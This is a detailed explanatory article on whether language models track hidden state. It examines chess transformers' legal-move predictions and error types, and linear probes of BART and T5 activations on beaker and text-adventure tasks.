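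The argument is strongest for the ending-square task with a plain UCI model, which has trained only on bare moves and is prompted with the first half of a move. RAP is closer to a probe, because the model learns from its letters, which are labels, to give the square that belongs to a piece type. A good score on the starting-square task may therefore show what a model can learn from such labels rather than what it would have learned from the moves alone. Unlike training an ordinary probe, training with RAP changes the model itself.

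RAP also reduces the time saved over probing, because it requires training the whole 12-layer network on annotated games, whereas a probe can be tiny by comparison. The thesis acknowledges that even fine-tuning can be too expensive for very large models such as GPT-3.

### What the prompts leave out

The starting-square task covers only pieces that can move. In the example, White has rooks on a1 and h1, but h1 is the only legal answer to the prompt R because White's pawn on a2 and knight on b1 block the rook on a1. A model that answers a1 has correctly located a rook but gets no credit. The same happens with a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. So the task still depends partly on the rules, although less than the ending-square task does.

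All 32 pieces are still on the board in the example, but the correct answers to all possible starting-square prompts include only seven of them: White's king, queen, two bishops, two knights and one rook. White's pawns are excluded, and Black's pieces can't be tested because it is White's turn. The researchers could add a white move and then prompt for a black piece, but that would test a different position. The ending-square task involves other pieces indirectly, when they block a path or attack the king. But a model can answer e2 to the prompt f1 without tracking Black's queen, as long as the queen is not attacking White's king or pinning the bishop.

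*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses a more complete test. After every move, its models must output the full position as 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for facts such as whose turn it is and whether each side may still castle. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are correct. The paper also uses games of random legal moves, in which habits from human play are of little help. But the models receive the correct labels for every position during training. The benchmark therefore measures how well a network can learn to track the board when trained directly to do so, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues wanted to know how much a model learns about the board by predicting moves.

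Prompts also can't show how a model stores the board, or whether it stores one at all. To answer the prompt f3, a model could search the list for the last move that ended on f3, find g1f3, and conclude that the piece is the original knight because no earlier move started or ended on g1. It could do this after the prompt arrives, without having kept a record of the other squares. Castling would require an exception, but a model could learn one. Li and colleagues accepted, based on the chess models' predicted moves, that the models appeared to track the board. In their own work on Othello, they studied the form of any internal representation.

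## What the chess model answered, and where it went wrong

Toshniwal and colleagues tested models trained on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 human games, using 1,000 prompts per task. With the largest training set, the model trained with some piece letters (RAP) always gave a correct square for the type of piece that moved next. Choosing a legal ending square was harder. On the same positions, the plain UCI model gave a legal ending square for 97.7 percent of the pieces that players moved next, but 91.9 percent of other pieces.

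These were small experiments even for 2021. The largest training set contained about 15 million moves, the standard model had 85 million parameters, and training took less than a day on a single consumer graphics card.

### Locating a piece

The table gives legal-move accuracy in percent.

| Task and notation | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting square, piece type moved next, RAP | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
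| Starting square, another piece type, RAP | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Ending square, piece moved next, plain UCI | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Ending square, piece moved next, RAP | 88.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Ending square, another piece, plain UCI | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Ending square, another piece, RAP | 80.4 | 87.9 | 93.1 |

Even with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts, the model's true error rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. Its R-precision for the piece type moved next was also 100.0 percent. Up to 280 of these prompts had more than one correct answer, for example when both of White's rooks could move, and in practically every such case the model ranked all the correct squares above the wrong ones.

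The model was less successful at choosing the piece the player actually moved. Its exact-move accuracy was 91.8 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for a random legal choice. If every prompt with more than one legal answer had exactly two, the model picked the right piece in about 71 percent of those cases, compared with 50 percent for random choice. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to chess strategy, since a model can track where both rooks are and still not predict which one a player will move.

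The scores at the smallest training size are harder to interpret. Of the 1,000 prompts for another piece type, 387 were for the king. Each side has only one king, and after castling it often stays on the same square for many moves, so a model could get many of these prompts right by always giving the king's most common square. The researchers report no score for a program that does this for each piece type, which would have shown how well the strategy works. It could not plausibly explain scores of 99.6 and 100.0 percent, because the positions come from the middle and end of games, when pieces have moved to many different squares.

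The "always piece type" variant (AP), which also includes the letters in the test history, scored 99.2 percent on the piece type moved next after training on only 15,000 games. Its 7.9-point lead over RAP shrank to 1.7 points with 50,000 games and disappeared with 200,000, when the model could find the pieces just as well without the letters in the history.

### What the piece letters add

The piece letters also improved the ending-square answers, which don't require a letter in the prompt. After training on 15,000 games, RAP raised legal-move accuracy on pieces moved next from 74.0 to 88.4 percent. After 50,000 games, the gain was only 2 points, and after 200,000 games, RAP scored 0.7 points lower than plain UCI, a difference of seven prompts. This doesn't show that the letters do harm when training data are plentiful, because each score has a statistical margin of about one point and the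 researchers report a single figure for each design, with no spread across repeated training runs.

RAP also lowered perplexity on complete games in plain UCI. Perplexity per move fell from 23.6 to 15.9 with the smallest training set, from 11.6 to 10.4 with the middle one and from 7.7 to 7.4 with the largest. A perplexity of 7.7 means the same uncertainty as an even choice among 7.7 moves. A typical middlegame position has about 30 legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues found the improvement surprising, given the mismatch between training and test games. They concluded that transformers can tolerate the mismatch and even benefit from the extra tokens.

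Adding the letters still helped much less than adding games. Plain UCI with 50,000 games reached 92.9 percent on the ending-square task, well above RAP with 15,000. Stöckl had also found that additional games clearly improved a chess model.

### Four kinds of illegal answer

The 2021 version by Toshniwal and colleagues sorts the illegal ending squares into four categories.

- **Unreachable:** no type of piece could move from the starting square to the answer on any board. Every model made fewer than five such errors.
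- **Wrong piece:** another type of piece could make the move, but not the one on the starting square. The paper calls this a "syntax" error.
- **Blocked path:** the piece moves in this way, but another piece is in its path or one of its own side's pieces occupies the ending square. In one example, a bishop on e4 cannot reach b7 because a pawn stands on c6.
- **King in check:** the move leaves the player's own king under attack. The paper calls this "pseudo legal".

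Each cell in the table below gives two error counts, both out of 1,000 prompts. The first is for the piece that moved next in the real game, and the second is for another piece.

| Notation and training games | Wrong piece | Blocked path | King in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI, 15,000 | 168 / 173 | 48 / 90 | 40 / 80 |
| RAP, 15,000 | 20 / 17 | 58 / 96 | 38 / 81 |
| AP, 15,000 | 1 / 3 | 99 / 126 | 29 / 81 |
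| Plain UCI, 50,000 | 16 / 15 | 30 / 54 | 25 / 72 |
| RAP, 50,000 | 3 / 7 | 30 / 56 | 18 / 55 |
| Plain UCI, 200,000 | 1 / 4 | 10 / 26 | 12 / 49 |
| RAP, 200,000 | 0 / 3 | 19 / 29 | 11 / 36 |

Wrong-piece errors almost vanish with more data. When the plain UCI model is tested on pieces that were moved next, they fall from 168 to 16 and then to 1. Unlike the RAP models behind the starting-square scores, the plain model never saw a piece letter in training, so it must have worked out from the moves alone what kind of piece stood on the starting square, or at least how that piece moves.

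The count misses some confusions. A queen can make any move that a rook or bishop can, so a model that treated a queen as a rook would never make a wrong-piece error. A model that mistook one piece type for another might also pick, by chance, a square that the real piece can reach. But these gaps can't explain why errors became so rare, because a model that regularly confused rooks with bishops would often give squares that the real piece could not reach.

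As the training set grew, blocked-path errors on the same prompts fell only from 48 to 30 to 10, and king-in-check errors from 40 to 25 to 12. At the largest training size, these two categories made up 22 of the remaining 23 errors.

The small-data results need care because each answer can fall into only one category. When a model answers as if a bishop were a rook, the paper counts a wrong-piece error, which doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a pawn in the bishop's path. At the smallest size, RAP cuts wrong-piece errors from 168 to 20 but seems to increase blocked-path errors from 48 to 58. Among prompts without a wrong-piece error, however, the share with a blocked-path error is 5.8 percent for plain UCI and 5.9 percent for RAP. The letters helped the model identify the moving piece but made no difference to how it handled obstacles.

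The AP model is the clearest example of how a model can almost always get the moving piece right and still fail to account for the pieces around it. Its wrong-piece errors fell to 1, but it made 99 blocked-path errors on pieces moved next, more than either of the other designs.

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that models can learn to identify the piece on a given square, but that keeping track of all the other pieces remains difficult even with large training sets. The error counts don't establish the second claim, because a model can choose a blocked path either by failing to track the obstacle or by failing to apply the rule that most pieces cannot jump over others. The RAP model trained on 200,000 games located a piece of the type moved next in all 1,000 positions, but gave an illegal ending square in 30 of them. This comparison doesn't show which failure occurred, because some of the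 obstacles may have been pawns or opposing pieces, whose locations the starting-square prompts don't test.

### Legal moves that people rarely play

When the prompt named a piece that the player did not move, the plain model's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 91.9 percent, a difference of 58 errors. Only 3 of these were wrong-piece errors, while 16 involved a blocked path and 37 left the king in check. The model tracked the type of an unexpected piece nearly as well as the type of the piece the player chose, and had trouble mainly with blocked paths and check.

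Toshniwal and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

1. Avoiding obstacles and checks may be hard to learn as a general procedure, so the model may "mimic" the moves in its training games instead.
2. The model trained only on games in which people tried to make sensible moves, and some of the other pieces had no sensible move available.
3. The prompts for other pieces ask for the king far more often, and king moves are especially likely to run into an attack.

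A more detailed count for the plain model trained on 200,000 games can be used to check the third explanation. The table shows how often a move left the king in check, excluding prompts where the model made a different kind of error.

| Situation before the move | Piece moved next | Another piece |
|---|---|---|
| King in check, king must move | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| King in check, another piece must move | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
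| King not in check, king must move | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| King not in check, another piece must move | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

The different mix of situations explains only part of the increase. If the model had failed at the same rate in each situation as it did on real moves, the prompts in the right-hand column would have produced about 21 errors instead of 49. The failure rate rose from 4 to 10 percent for king moves when the king was not in check, and from 27 to 48 percent for moves by other pieces when the king was in check. The second comparison rests on few prompts.

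When the king is in check and another piece has to move, that piece must block the attack or capture the attacker. Often only one of the many squares it could normally reach is legal. In one of the paper's examples, the only legal move for Black's queen on c8 is to c7, where White can capture it. The model answered c6. A human player would almost certainly have moved something else, so the training games offer little guidance for this prompt.

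The zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look. This error occurs only when a piece exposes its own king by moving away, and most positions contain no piece that could do so. The prompts also leave out any piece without a legal move, which removes many pinned pieces from the test. Toshniwal and colleagues show an example of this error, a bishop move that exposes the black king, although their count includes none.

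Errors involving blocked paths follow a similar pattern. For rooks, the error rate rises from 3 in 355 on real moves to 17 in 267 on others. Knights can jump, so the only error of this kind is landing on a piece of their own side, which the model did once in each set. The blocked moves of rooks, bishops and queens were also longer on average than the legal ones. A longer move crosses more squares that may be occupied, so a model would fail more often on long moves whether it checked the squares imperfectly or copied familiar moves without checking them.

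These results give some support to the imitation explanation. A model that reliably computed which squares were blocked should handle unusual rook moves about as well as equally difficult common ones. But the training objective could also explain the results. Ranking a pointless legal move above an illegal one barely lowers a language model's training loss if neither occurs in its training games, so the model could track every piece correctly and still rank them in the wrong order. Training on random legal games would help separate the two explanations, because pointless moves would then be as common as sensible ones.

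R-precision shows the same gap between sensible moves and legal ones. At the largest training size, R-precision for the ending square of the piece moved next was 85.6 percent with plain UCI and 86.1 percent with RAP. The model's top answer was nearly always legal, but further down its list it ranked some illegal squares above legal ones. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this from a model trained on human games. The contrast with the starting-square task supports their view. A piece that can move usually has a sensible move at some point in a game, but many of its possible destinations are poor in almost any game.

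Exact-move accuracy measures how often the model predicts the square the player actually moved to. The plain model did so on 52.0 percent of prompts, compared with 19.6 percent for a random legal choice. Good predictions require some knowledge of strategy, so the misses on the other 48 percent are only weak evidence that the model had lost track of the board.

### Networks with less access to earlier moves

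Full attention covers all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Because long texts therefore require much more computation, Toshniwal and colleagues trained four alternatives.

The simplest was the same transformer with attention limited to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. The Reformer sorts tokens into groups with similar vectors and compares them mainly within those groups. The Performer uses random features to approximate full attention, which takes less computation. The LSTM, an older kind of network, has no attention. It reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers, which is its only record of the game so far.

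In the table, the first number is again legal-move accuracy for pieces moved next, and the second is the same measure for other pieces. All these models were trained on plain UCI.

| Network | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 74.0 / 65.5 | 92.9 / 85.8 | 97.7 / 91.9 |
| Transformer, 50-token window | 69.5 / 60.4 | 86.0 / 80.9 | unclear |
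| Reformer | 71.0 / 61.5 | 86.4 / 76.6 | 88.0 / 77.0 |
| Performer | 65.4 / 57.9 | 89.2 / 80.5 | 95.8 / 90.5 |
| LSTM | 60.2 / 52.5 | 73.8 / 67.2 | 93.4 / 86.1 |

The missing entry seems to come from a copying mistake. For the largest training set, the paper lists the same five results for the Performer and the model with the 50-token window: legal-move accuracies of 95.8 and 90.5 percent, R-precisions of 84.5 and 82.7 percent, and an exact-move accuracy of 51.6 percent. The two models' results differ by several points on the smaller training sets, so five identical results are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

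The separate error counts suggest that the Performer's row is correct. On pieces moved next, the Performer made 8 wrong-piece, 18 blocked-path and 16 king-in-check errors. That is 42 errors in 1,000 prompts, or exactly 95.8 percent accuracy. Its 95 errors on other pieces also match the 90.5 percent. No such count exists for the 50-token window, so its true result is unknown. The paper's statement that the Performer did not significantly outperform the window at this size therefore has no reliable basis.

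The identical rows appear in both the 2021 version and the 2022 AAAI paper. Li and colleagues cite the earlier version in their work on Othello-GPT, but the other results in the main tables are also the same in both. The AAAI paper leaves out the detailed error counts and describes the Reformer and Performer as having "approximate" rather than "partial" attention. "Approximate" suits the Performer better, since it estimates attention to the whole history instead of ignoring part of it.

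Full attention gave the best results at every training set size, but with 200,000 games the Performer came within 2 points of it. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract of Toshniwal and colleagues, which says that transformers' success at this task depends on access to the entire game history. On pieces moved next, the Performer made more wrong-piece errors than the full transformer at every size: 235 against 168 with the smallest training set, then 41 against 16, and 8 against 1 with the largest. The researchers suggest that it had more trouble finding the earlier moves that reveal which piece stands on the starting square.

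Besides their access to the past, the networks differ in size and in how easily they could be trained. The LSTMs had 24 or 32 million parameters, compared with 85 million for the standard transformer. The Reformer was difficult to train on the largest set, and its loss began to rise after only a couple of passes through the games. The researchers had to change its training schedule, and the Reformer software they used was still unfinished. The Reformer's small gain from 50,000 to 200,000 games may therefore be due to poor training rather than its kind of attention.

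Larger transformers helped only when there were enough training games. Toshniwal and colleagues compared the standard 12-layer model with a 24-layer version that also uses longer vectors. After 15,000 games, the larger model was worse on pieces moved next, at 67.8 against 74.0 percent. It had probably overfitted, learning details of its few training games that did not carry over to new ones. After 200,000 games, it was slightly better on pieces moved next, at 98.2 against 97.7 percent, and also better on other pieces, at 94.6 against 91.9 percent. Stöckl had found no clear influence of model size.

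### One behaviour, several possible mechanisms

In chess, the current position determines which moves are legal, apart from a few details such as whether the king has already moved, which rules out castling. A model with a complete, current record of the board could therefore largely ignore the earlier moves. A transformer that benefits from the full history may lack such a record and instead search the list of moves each time.

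The experiment with the 50-token window can't show how the unrestricted model solves the task. The researchers trained the restricted model separately, so its lower score shows only that the task is harder to learn with a narrow window. A narrow window also doesn't completely cut off the distant past in a network with 12 layers. If the limit applies at each layer, a vector can collect information from the previous 50 tokens and pass it to a later vector at the next layer, so information about an early move can still reach the last vector in several steps.

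The LSTM cannot look back at the list of moves. Its only access to the game is a few thousand numbers that it updates with each token. It scored 93.4 percent on pieces moved next, so such a running summary can hold enough information for most prompts. A full transformer could develop a similar summary or search the list of moves, and its answers would often be the same either way.

Davis and Sukthankar (2024) later studied the chess transformer's attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from other tokens, and sorted them by the kinds of chess pattern they follow. They also found that the early layers are already very good at predicting the moves that the full model ranks highly. Part of the model's play may therefore depend on patterns detected early, but these predictions could come from a partial record of the board as easily as from common habits in human games.

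## Reading beakers and rooms from a text model's activations

A chess model's answers don't show whether it keeps a record of the board or searches the list of moves each time. Examining its activations is one way to find out. In June 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe on the activations of two text models, BART and T5, and measured how often it correctly gave the final contents of a beaker or the location of a key.

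BART and T5 each have an encoder, which turns the input into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes new text based on these vectors. Li, Nye and Andreas used small versions of BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Both models had already been trained on large collections of English text, a stage called pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned them to continue short texts about beakers or rooms. Finally, they froze the encoder and trained the probe on its output.

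### Seven beakers and a few rooms

The beaker texts come from Alchemy, a data set that Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) introduced in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* to train programs to turn everyday instructions into formal commands. Each example starts with seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by five instructions to drain, pour or mix. A program generated the changes to the beakers at random, and paid online workers described each change in their own words.

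Long and colleagues wanted instructions that depend on context, such as "mix" or "throw the rest out", where a reader has to work out which beaker is meant before working out what happens to it. The program therefore favoured beakers and actions that it had just used. This probably also left more of the other beakers untouched, which matters for the results below.

Li, Nye and Andreas added an opening description in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 1 red". This lets a reader, in principle, calculate the contents of every beaker after each instruction. They used 3,657 examples for training and 245 for testing.

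The texts about rooms come from TextWorld, software that generates text adventure games. The player types commands such as "open chest", and the game describes what happens. *TextWorld* (2018) presents the software as an environment for training programs to play such games. Li, Nye and Andreas had three programs play, one perfectly and two with some random actions. They used 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 transcripts from nine other worlds for testing. Every world had the same layout of rooms, but the objects were in different places.

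### True, false or unknown

A player who has not opened a chest can't know what is in it. Li, Nye and Andreas handled such gaps in knowledge with a concept from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that studies how each sentence changes what a listener knows.

A situation is a complete description of a small world. It makes every proposition either true or false, whether the proposition concerns a property, such as locked(door), or a relation, such as contains(chest, key). An information state is the set of all situations that are compatible with the text so far. For an information state *I* and a proposition *φ*:

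- *I*(*φ*) = T if *φ* is true in every situation in *I*
- *I*(*φ*) = F if *φ* is false in every situation in *I*
- *I*(*φ*) = ? if *φ* is true in some situations and false in others

Suppose a world has three propositions: the chest contains a key, the chest contains an apple, and someone has eaten the apple. There are eight combinations of true and false, but an eaten apple can't be in the chest, which leaves six possible situations. The next sentence, "The only thing in the chest is an old key," leaves two. In both, the chest contains the key and not the apple, so the first proposition is true and the second is false, although the sentence doesn't mention the apple. They differ on whether someone has eaten the apple, so the third proposition is unknown.

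In Alchemy, the text gives the beakers' initial contents and every instruction has a definite effect, so the information state always consists of a single situation.

TextWorld was harder to label because the software lists what is true in the game world, but not what a reader of the transcript could know. A fixed rule, such as treating everything in unvisited rooms as unknown, would ignore what an experienced player can guess, for example that the refrigerator is in the kitchen. Li, Nye and Andreas instead trained a separate copy of BART to predict from transcripts which propositions were true, and labelled a proposition unknown when this model was not confident enough. The TextWorld labels therefore depend partly on a language model, and they could favour a probe of a similar model.

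### The three parts of the probe

Let *E*(*x*) be the vectors the encoder computes for a text *x*. For each proposition *φ*, the probe combines two vectors, one for the proposition and one for the thing it is about.

1. **The embedded proposition.** The researchers write the proposition as a short sentence, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and run it through the same encoder on its own. They then average the vectors of its tokens:

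   embed(*φ*) = mean(*E*(sentence for *φ*)).

2. **The localizer.** This part selects certain tokens in the text and averages their vectors:

   loc(*φ*, *E*(*x*)) = mean(*E*(*x*) at the chosen tokens).

In Alchemy, these are the eight tokens of the beaker's opening description. In TextWorld, they are all mentions of the object, or of both objects if the proposition is a relation.

3. **The classifier.** In Alchemy, it computes a score for each possible content of the beaker:

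   score(*φ*) = embed(*φ*) · (*W* loc(*φ*, *E*(*x*)) + *b*).

   The proposition with the highest score counts as true and all others about that beaker count as false. In TextWorld, the classifier computes three scores for each proposition, one for each value *k* among T, F and ?:

   score*ₖ*(*φ*) = embed(*φ*)ᵀ *Wₖ* loc(*φ*, *E*(*x*)) + *bₖ*.

   The highest score determines the answer.

Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. The Alchemy classifier is linear. The TextWorld classifier is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of its two input vectors when the other is fixed. The appendix describes the probe as having two parameters, but *W* is a square table that contains 589,824 weights when the vectors have 768 numbers each.

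The localizer limits what the probe can compute by itself. In Alchemy, the probe has no access to the instructions' vectors, so even a powerful probe could not work out the effects of the pouring and draining. Information about a later instruction can reach the opening description's vectors only through the encoder's attention.

This works only because the encoders of BART and T5 are bidirectional. Tang and colleagues studied a causal model, CodeLlama-13B, on texts about objects in boxes, so they probed the last token instead. Linear probes predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90 percent accuracy. Probes for the location of each object, regardless of which box was queried, stayed below 30 percent on objects mentioned in the text. In that model, the last token doesn't seem to encode the whole situation in a form that a linear probe can decode.

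### An example with two beakers

Suppose the text is "The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 1 green. Pour the second beaker into the first." The first beaker ends up with 3 green and the second is empty.

For the first beaker, the localizer averages the vectors for "the first beaker has 2 green" and the comma after it. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that multiplying the average by *W* and adding *b* gives (1, 2). The classifier then takes the dot product of this vector with each embedded proposition by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

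| Contents of the first beaker | Invented embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 green | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 green | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Empty | (−1, 0.5) | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The probe gives its highest score to 3 green, which is correct, although "3 green" appears nowhere in the text. Without the instruction, the correct answer would be 2 green, and for that to score highest, the encoder would have to produce different vectors for the same eight tokens. The probe repeats the calculation for the second beaker, using that beaker's description.

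Li, Nye and Andreas report two scores. Entity EM (exact match) is the share of entities for which the probe gets every fact right. In Alchemy, an entity is one beaker, and in TextWorld it is an object or a pair of objects. State EM is the share of situations in which the probe gets every fact right. If the probe wrongly answered 2 green for the first beaker but correctly gave the second as empty, Entity EM for this text would be 50 percent and State EM would be zero.

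### Three in four beakers correct

The table shows the results for Alchemy in percent. The random network is an untrained transformer. Two baselines use no network. "No change" always predicts a beaker's initial contents, and "most common" always predicts the most frequent final contents.

| Source of the answer | Entity EM | State EM |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 |
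| Probe on a random network | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| No change | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Most common | 32.4 | 0.0 |

An Entity EM of 75 percent is compatible with a State EM of only 14 percent, because State EM requires the probe to get all seven beakers right. If it gets each beaker right with a probability of 0.75, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right with a probability of 0.75⁷, or about 0.13. For T5's Entity EM, the same calculation gives 14.0 percent, almost exactly the actual State EM. BART's State EM is only about half of what independence would predict. Its probe must have made at least one error in an unusually large share of situations, instead of concentrating its errors in a few hard ones.

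The "no change" baseline is the more informative comparison for Entity EM. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so most beakers still have their initial contents at any given moment. The baseline repeats those initial contents, which is right for 62.7 percent of beakers. It never gets a whole situation right, because at least one beaker has changed. The probe must decode that change to get a whole situation right, so T5's 14.3 percent can't come from copying alone.

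The random network scored 2.2 points higher than "no change". Even untrained attention mixes some information about the rest of the text into the vectors of the opening description. Training improved the decoding of single beakers by about 10 points over this network in both models, a much smaller effect than the 75 percent alone might suggest.

### The beakers the probe gets wrong

Li, Nye and Andreas found that the BART probe was wrong on 13.3 percent of the beakers whose contents had not changed and on 44.6 percent of those whose contents had. The error rate also rose with the number of instructions, from 11.3 percent after one to 24.7 percent after two, 30.4 percent after three and 33.4 percent after four.

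The four rates average 25.0 percent, which matches BART's Entity EM, so the test seems to cover four situations from each of the 245 examples, or 980 in all. If so, the probe recovered 74 complete situations from BART and 140 from T5.

After a single instruction, BART's probe still did better than "no change". At least one of the seven beakers has changed by then, so "no change" is wrong on at least 14.3 percent of beakers, while the probe was wrong on 11.3 percent.

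The probe made only two kinds of error. In 36.8 percent of the errors, it gave the beaker's initial contents, and in the other 63.2 percent, it predicted that the beaker was empty. It never gave the right colour with the wrong new amount, for example.

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed the experiment and found that these two answers are also right most of the time. They report figures for three groups of beakers.

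| Final contents | Share of beakers (%) |
|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 62.7 |
| Empty, but not at the start | 24.9 |
| Changed, but not empty | 12.4 |

Kim and Schuster call the first two groups trivial. The first requires no tracking of changes. In the second, an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" often gives the answer by itself. Only the third group requires combining the initial contents with the instructions. In the two-beaker example, the first beaker belongs to this group because its 3 green come from adding 2 and 1. The probe was right on 86.8 percent of the trivial cases and 3.1 percent of the third group.

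Together, the two analyses suggest that the probe hardly ever answered anything other than "same as at the start" or "empty". All its wrong answers were one of these two, and so were all its correct answers, except those for about 0.4 percent of beakers. Kim and Schuster don't specify whether their figures describe BART or T5, so this assumes that the two probes behaved alike. A program that always chose correctly between these two answers would score 87.6 percent, more than either probe. The pattern also explains BART's low State EM, because most pours leave the receiving beaker with new contents, and a single error there makes the whole situation count as wrong.

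Kim and Schuster find no conclusive evidence in the experiment that language models can track changes beyond the trivial cases. They leave open whether the models lack the ability or the test was unsuitable. To address this, they created a new test about boxes that questions the models directly.

To choose well between "same as at the start" and "empty", the probe still needs activations that link an instruction to the right beaker. The instruction may refer to "the last red beaker" or just "it", so the encoder has to connect such phrases with a description earlier in the text. The trained encoders did so more often than the random network. But the scores don't show that the encoders calculated new contents when liquids were combined.

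Some of the errors may come from the workers' language rather than from the changes themselves. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained and tested BART on artificial instructions with fixed wording, Entity EM rose from 75.0 to 88.2 percent and State EM from 7.6 to 35.9 percent. The fixed wording probably helped, but the artificial set may also have contained a different mix of instructions, and the paper doesn't report how many beakers in that set were trivial.

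Li, Nye and Andreas state that their analysis doesn't separate errors in the model from errors in the probe. If the probe classifies a full beaker as empty, the encoder may have got the state wrong, or the linear classifier may have failed to decode a correct one. The distinction matters for the claim that the activations represent the beakers. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophical theories require a representation to carry information about something, to influence behaviour and to be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy bears only on the first condition.

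### Chests, keys and compass directions

The scores for TextWorld were much higher, but so were some of the baselines.

| Source of the answer | Entity EM | State EM |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on a random network | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Here, always giving the most common answer works better for single entities than probing a random network. Kim and Schuster found that many propositions have the same value in every game. The chest of drawers, for example, is always in the bedroom, so a probe can learn the answer without using the transcript. Their version of the baseline, which gives the most common answer from the training data, reached 88.5 percent, about 8 points below T5's 96.9 percent.

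State EM separates the probe from the baselines more clearly, because a program that ignores the transcript almost never gets a whole situation right. As in Alchemy, small chances of error add up. If each situation contained 20 entities or pairs and errors were independent, the probe's accuracy of 96.9 percent would give a State EM of about 53 percent.

The remaining errors were mostly about relations. The T5 probe got all properties right in 98.5 percent of situations, but got all relations right in only 54.4 percent. The BART probe's error rate was 0.04 percent for whether something was open, 1.2 percent for whether one thing was in another, 6.2 percent for whether one thing was on another, and 11.8 percent for compass directions between rooms.

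The errors on directions are surprising, because the layout of the rooms never changed. Li, Nye and Andreas suggest that the text gives directions less explicitly than other facts. A reader can read directly in a transcript that the player put the key in the drawer, but has to infer that the kitchen is east of the bedroom from the player being in the bedroom, typing "go east" and later arriving in the kitchen, possibly with many other actions in between. The answer key may add to the difficulty, since the same direction can be marked unknown in one transcript and true in another.

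Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that a State EM of 53.8 percent is low for tasks that most people would find very simple. They didn't test people, but Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) did in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, using short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. When readers named an object's final location under time pressure, their accuracy fell from 87.2 percent with one object and one place to 65.0 percent with three objects and three places. The stories differ too much from TextWorld for a direct comparison, but the results show that people also lose track of simple situations.

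### Did the models learn this from general text?

Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether the decodable information came from pretraining on general text or from fine-tuning on beakers and rooms. They removed one stage of training at a time and trained a new probe on each version of the model. The scores are again in percent. For models without pretraining, they report only the best result among several network sizes.

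| Training of the model | Alchemy, Entity EM | Alchemy, State EM | TextWorld, Entity EM | TextWorld, State EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Pretraining only, BART | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Pretraining only, T5 | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Both, BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Both, T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |

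They conclude that pretraining contributed far more. The table supports this for single entities. T5 scored 74.1 percent on Alchemy without fine-tuning, only 1.4 points below its final score. A network trained only on Alchemy scored 62.8 percent, which is lower than an untrained network and about the same as "no change".

Fine-tuning was also important for whole situations, more than tripling T5's State EM on Alchemy and more than doubling BART's on TextWorld. On TextWorld, pretraining and fine-tuning together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Fine-tuning alone raised State EM by 3.1 points over the random network and pretraining alone raised BART's by 11.9 points, but both together raised it by 37.4.

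The networks without pretraining had only 3,657 short examples, so their low scores don't show that a model needs general text to learn to track beakers. More beaker texts might have raised those scores. The chess models of Toshniwal and colleagues also started from scratch, and they made far fewer errors with 200,000 training games than with 15,000.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns only as much about the situation as it needs to predict the text. *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022) describes a more direct method, in which a second decoder must predict a description of the situation from the encoder's output. This pushes the encoder to store the situation, whereas Li, Nye and Andreas wanted to find out what it stores without this extra training.

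### How far the code is linear

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the activations "support a linear readout" of each entity's properties and relations. A linear probe achieved the scores above, so some of this information can be read out linearly. Two further experiments in the appendix show how much the claim depends on the probe's design.

In the first, the researchers had the BART probe represent each proposition as a list of numbers describing the beaker's contents, instead of running a sentence through the encoder. With two beakers and the colours green, red and brown, the proposition that the second beaker has 3 red becomes [0, 1, 0, 3, 0]. The first two numbers identify the beaker, and the other three give the amount of each colour. A small network with a hidden layer, trained together with the probe, turned this list into a vector of the usual length. Entity EM fell from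 75.0 to 45.7 percent and State EM from 7.6 to 0.7 percent.

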